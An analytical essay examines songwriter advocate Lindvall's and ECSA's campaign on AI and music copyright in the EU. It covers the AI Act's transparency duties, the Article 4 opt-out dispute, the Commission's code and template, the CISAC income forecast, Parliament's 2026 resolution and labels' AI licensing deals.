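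That was a joint text, and Lindvall's own contributions are harder to date. She opened ECSA's *Creators Conference 2023* in Brussels that March, but the speakers in its AI session were the Dutch songwriter Arriën Molema and the lawyer Florian Koempel. Her first known AI panel was at MaMA in Paris on 12 October 2023. She moderated two more in Groningen in January 2024, and on 22 February she presented ECSA's position at an EU conference on music. By then, negotiators had agreed on the Act, which Parliament passed on 13 March.

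ECSA had done most of its lobbying through joint statements. In July 2023, ECSA and 12 other organisations called for openness about the copyrighted works used in AI training. The final AI Act requires some disclosure, but Parliament had added a similar duty to its version a month before that statement, so ECSA can't claim much credit for the idea.

The earliest substantial text on AI under Lindvall's own name seems to be her foreword to ECSA's *Activity report* (2024). She welcomed the AI Act as "a positive first step" and praised its transparency obligations. By August 2025 she was calling the measures for applying it "toothless and disappointing".

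### Why transparency comes first

Like ECSA, Lindvall wants consent, payment and transparency from AI companies. She says that AI can be useful to songwriters and that she opposes only unlicensed AI. She makes her fullest argument in *Opening keynote* (2026), which she gave at an ECSA conference in Brussels on 2 June. The next speaker was Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology.

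If a songwriter refuses permission, she can't tell whether a company has respected her refusal unless it discloses its training data. If she wants to be paid, she has to show that the company used her song, and the company holds the evidence. Björn Ulvaeus, a co-founder of Auddly and the president of CISAC, made the same case in his *Statement on the EU AI Regulation* while the EU was negotiating the Act. He wrote that without transparency, creators' rights to authorise uses and be paid would be "impossible to implement".

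A model's output sometimes reveals what it was trained on. When the big American record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024, they said that some of the generated tracks contained real producers' audio tags, the short spoken signatures that producers put on their recordings. The ABA Journal also reported that Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a body that certifies models trained on licensed data, had easily produced songs resembling Queen's and Abba's. But this kind of evidence mostly helps the owners of famous songs, and the writer of an obscure album track would probably never find out that a model had been trained on it.

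Transparency is essential for consent, but less so for payment. Many European countries charge a levy on devices that people use for private copying, and share the money among rightsholders without knowing who copied what. A levy on AI companies could work the same way. But it would not let rightsholders refuse the use of their work, and the money would probably be divided according to existing airplay and sales. Lindvall therefore has good reason to want more than a levy.

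She also told the conference that AI companies had taken all the music available online. This is unproven for the industry as a whole but close to the truth for Suno, which told an American court in August 2024 that it had trained on essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet.

### Can a songwriter opt out?

The main legal dispute is about the text and data mining exception in the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which allows copying for automated analysis. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, as long as they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

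Many AI developers take this to mean that they may train on anything lawfully accessible whose owner hasn't opted out. The AI Act gives them a good argument, because it requires providers to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for wider access to knowledge, also reads the Act this way. Its *Rebooting the debate* (2024) reports the group's president, Paul Keller, as saying that the Act had upheld and reinforced both articles, though he agreed that creative workers whose work trains AI needed some way to be paid.

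Lindvall replies that the exceptions were meant to help universities and researchers, with little harm to authors. That describes Article 3 well, but legislators added Article 4 partly for businesses. Her stronger point is that generated songs compete with the songs used to make them. Under EU and international law, an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and one that helps a machine supply cheap substitutes may well do so. The courts have only begun to deal with this. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for the German collecting society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that Article 4 did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised.

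She also says that opting out is "practically impossible" for a songwriter who works with several co-writers, publishers, labels and collecting societies. This is true of a writer acting alone, whose song may be on dozens of websites. She doesn't control their instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. A collecting society can reserve rights for all its members, as the French society SACEM did in 2023, but this doesn't affect copies companies had already made, and it is still hard to check whether companies comply.

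At the conference, Lindvall quoted the film director and British peer Beeban Kidron, who asked whether shopkeepers should have to opt out of shoplifters. The comparison works only if the copying is illegal by default, as shoplifting is. That is in dispute, because Article 4, if it applies, makes the copying legal until the owner objects.

### Three documents from Brussels

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. In the weeks before, the Commission published a code of practice, guidelines on which models the duties cover, and a template for the summary. As ECSA's president, Lindvall criticised all three in her August interview with Creatives Unite.

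She said the code was voluntary and contained "only weak commitments". Companies that sign it promise, among other things, not to bypass paywalls, to exclude known piracy sites, to obey machine-readable opt-outs and to accept complaints from rightsholders. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The commitments do little for a songwriter, since the standard opt-out is a file on a website that usually belongs to somebody else. ECSA and its allies had already rejected the code's third draft in March 2025, saying it misread copyright law.

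Meta refused to sign for the opposite reason. It thought the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. In a submission to the Commission that October, Meta (2025) argued more generally that the number and complexity of EU digital rules were damaging Europe's competitiveness.

Lindvall complained that summaries based on the template would be too general to show authors whether a company had used their work, and she is right. The Commission's own *General FAQ* says that the summary should help copyright holders exercise their rights, but its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims only at a "common minimal baseline". Providers have to name their main data collections and describe the rest. For scraped material, they list the top 10%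 of internet domains by amount of content taken; smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A songwriter might learn that a company had scraped a lyrics site and guess that her lyrics were included, but she would not find the titles of individual songs in the summary.

Lindvall's quarrel is partly with the Act she had welcomed, because the Commission had to work within its terms. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", which its preamble says should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and should protect trade secrets. Virkkunen defended the template as an easy-to-use document that would help companies comply and build trust. Her defence appears in the announcement that the Maltese data protection regulator, the IDPC, reproduced as *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*.

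Developers think the choice and mixture of training data helps make one model better than another, so a full list could help their competitors. Lindvall compared this to a fast-food company that steals its ingredients and then calls them a trade secret. Even Coca-Cola, she said, has to show what goes into each bottle. The Coca-Cola comparison doesn't help her much, because the label lists the secret part of the recipe only as "natural flavourings", which is about as much detail as the template requires. A better reply to the developers is that a list of songs needn't reveal how a company selected, weighted or processed them. A public body could also hold the list in confidence and tell each writer only about her own works.

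Her most serious objection was to the guidelines, which she said clearly placed music generators such as Suno and Udio outside the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The basic test for such a model has two parts, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), from a British society for technology lawyers. The developer must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations, to train the model. The model must also be able to produce language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video, a list that does not include music.

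This supports Lindvall, although the test is based on types of output, not on companies. The Act also requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of tasks, and making songs is a narrow one, even if a program that sings lyrics is arguably producing language as audio. It is odd, from a songwriter's point of view, that the provider of a chatbot that can write a verse may have to publish a summary of its training content, while the provider of a program that produces the whole record may not.

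Virkkunen justified the guidelines as giving companies, from start-ups to major developers, legal certainty about whether the rules applied to them. Lindvall overstated the problem when she said the gap left authors "without any credible rules". Copyright law applies to Suno whether or not the AI Act's duties do, and a separate part of the Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio as machine-made. But songwriters lose the right to a summary of the training data, which they would need before deciding whether to sue.

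### From eight per cent to six

To show how much creators could lose, Lindvall relies on a forecast that CISAC commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy and published in December 2024. The consultants projected how fast the market for AI-generated music would grow by 2028, how much human work it would replace, and what creators would lose if the law didn't change. They estimated that 24% of music creators' income would be at risk in 2028 and that losses over five years would total €10 billion.

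Lindvall told Creatives Unite that income "will decrease" by 24%, but this is a forecast and less certain than her wording suggests. It depends heavily on how much listening and licensing moves to AI-generated music, which nobody knew in 2024. CISAC also has an interest in the result, since its members are the collecting societies that would handle much of any licence money.

According to the study, generated music will take about 20% of streaming revenue by 2028. Lindvall said this would squeeze authors' share from 8% to "a mere 6%". Of every €100 in streaming revenue, €80 would be left for human music, and 8% of that is €6.40. The share would therefore fall by a fifth, to 6.4%, rather than by a quarter, to 6%. She or the study may have rounded down. The calculation assumes that writers get nothing from the generated tracks. Their income might not fall with their share. If total streaming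 revenue grew by 25% over the same period, 6.4% of it would be worth as much as 8% was before.

Lindvall told the June conference that the streaming service Deezer was receiving 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all uploads. But in November 2025, Deezer said such tracks made up only about 0.5% of its streams, and it believed many of those plays were fraudulent. For generated music to reach 20% of revenue by 2028, people would have to listen to far more of it. Some generated acts do find an audience, such as the Velvet Sundown, which had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. Because Spotify divides royalties pro rata, their plays leave slightly less for everyone else.

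### What Parliament voted for

In 2025 Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted a report on copyright and generative AI for the European Parliament. Lindvall welcomed the draft. By her account, it rejected the use of Article 4 for training generative AI and called on the Commission to make providers pay immediately. It also proposed that courts should presume a company had used protected works. She wanted Parliament to keep and strengthen these points.

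The legal affairs committee adopted the report on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to ECSA (2026). The full Parliament adopted it on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Lindvall called the vote "an important step" in a statement released by ECSA (2026), and urged the Commission to propose a new law.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) includes some of what she wanted. It calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, and for models to be kept off the EU market if their makers ignore EU copyright law. But the final text no longer rejects the use of Article 4 and only "notes the ambiguities" in how the directive applies. It asks the Commission to examine whether a solution is possible on payment for past use. It also suggests that the EU's intellectual property office could manage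 a list of opt-outs, which would build on the system Lindvall considers unworkable.

The presumption survived, but only for companies that had not met the transparency requirements. A court would assume that such a company had used a songwriter's work unless the company proved otherwise. In her keynote, Lindvall left out this condition and described the presumption as applying to any AI service operating in the EU. The condition would give companies a strong incentive to publish a complete list, because they could avoid the presumption by doing so.

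None of this is law. Parliament's resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose the legislation. Glynn (2026) reported in *The Ivors Academy urges Irish Government to use EU Presidency* that in July 2026 the Ivors Academy was still asking for that legislation and urged Ireland to use its six-month presidency of the EU Council to lead on the subject.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that breach their existing duties under the AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even strict enforcement would not give Lindvall the list she wants, because a provider can fill in the template correctly without naming any songs.

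### Consent from the writer or the publisher?

While the EU was discussing the law, the music companies began making their own deals. ECSA had welcomed the major labels' 2024 lawsuits against Suno and Udio, despite its "strong disagreements" with the labels. In autumn 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both companies. The settlements included plans for licensed services. Lindvall complained in her keynote that writers knew almost nothing about such deals, including whether they would get any of the money.

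The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, had also noted that authors and performers were receiving new types of contract from publishers and producers. In April 2026 Billboard reported that clauses allowing labels to use recordings for AI training had begun to appear, particularly in Germany and France (cited in Music Business Worldwide, *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups*).

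On 22 June 2026, 29 organisations published an open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. They wrote that major labels and publishers were telling artists and songwriters that they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and were making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. They want specific consent for each purpose, a stated split of the revenue between creator, label and AI company, and a way to withdraw. They also want writers to be able to refuse without being penalised.

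ECSA and the Ivors Academy signed the letter. Lindvall did not sign it personally and it does not quote her, but its three principles of consent, compensation and transparency match her demands. The 29 signatories make the coalition look somewhat broader than it was, because 18 of them were members of another signatory, the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA). More groups joined later, including the British Musicians' Union, and the list in EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* has 37 names.

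Individual consent would be hard to organise for songs. If all three writers of "A Better Man" had to agree to every AI use, one refusal could keep the song out of a licence the other two wanted. An AI company that needs millions of songs would much rather deal with a few large rightsholders. In her keynote, Lindvall proposed collective management, in which societies license everyone's work and pay small writers as well as big ones. STIM began offering AI companies such a licence in September 2025. But a collective licence is practical because the society doesn't have to ask each writer about each use, and the letter's signatories want writers to be asked each time.
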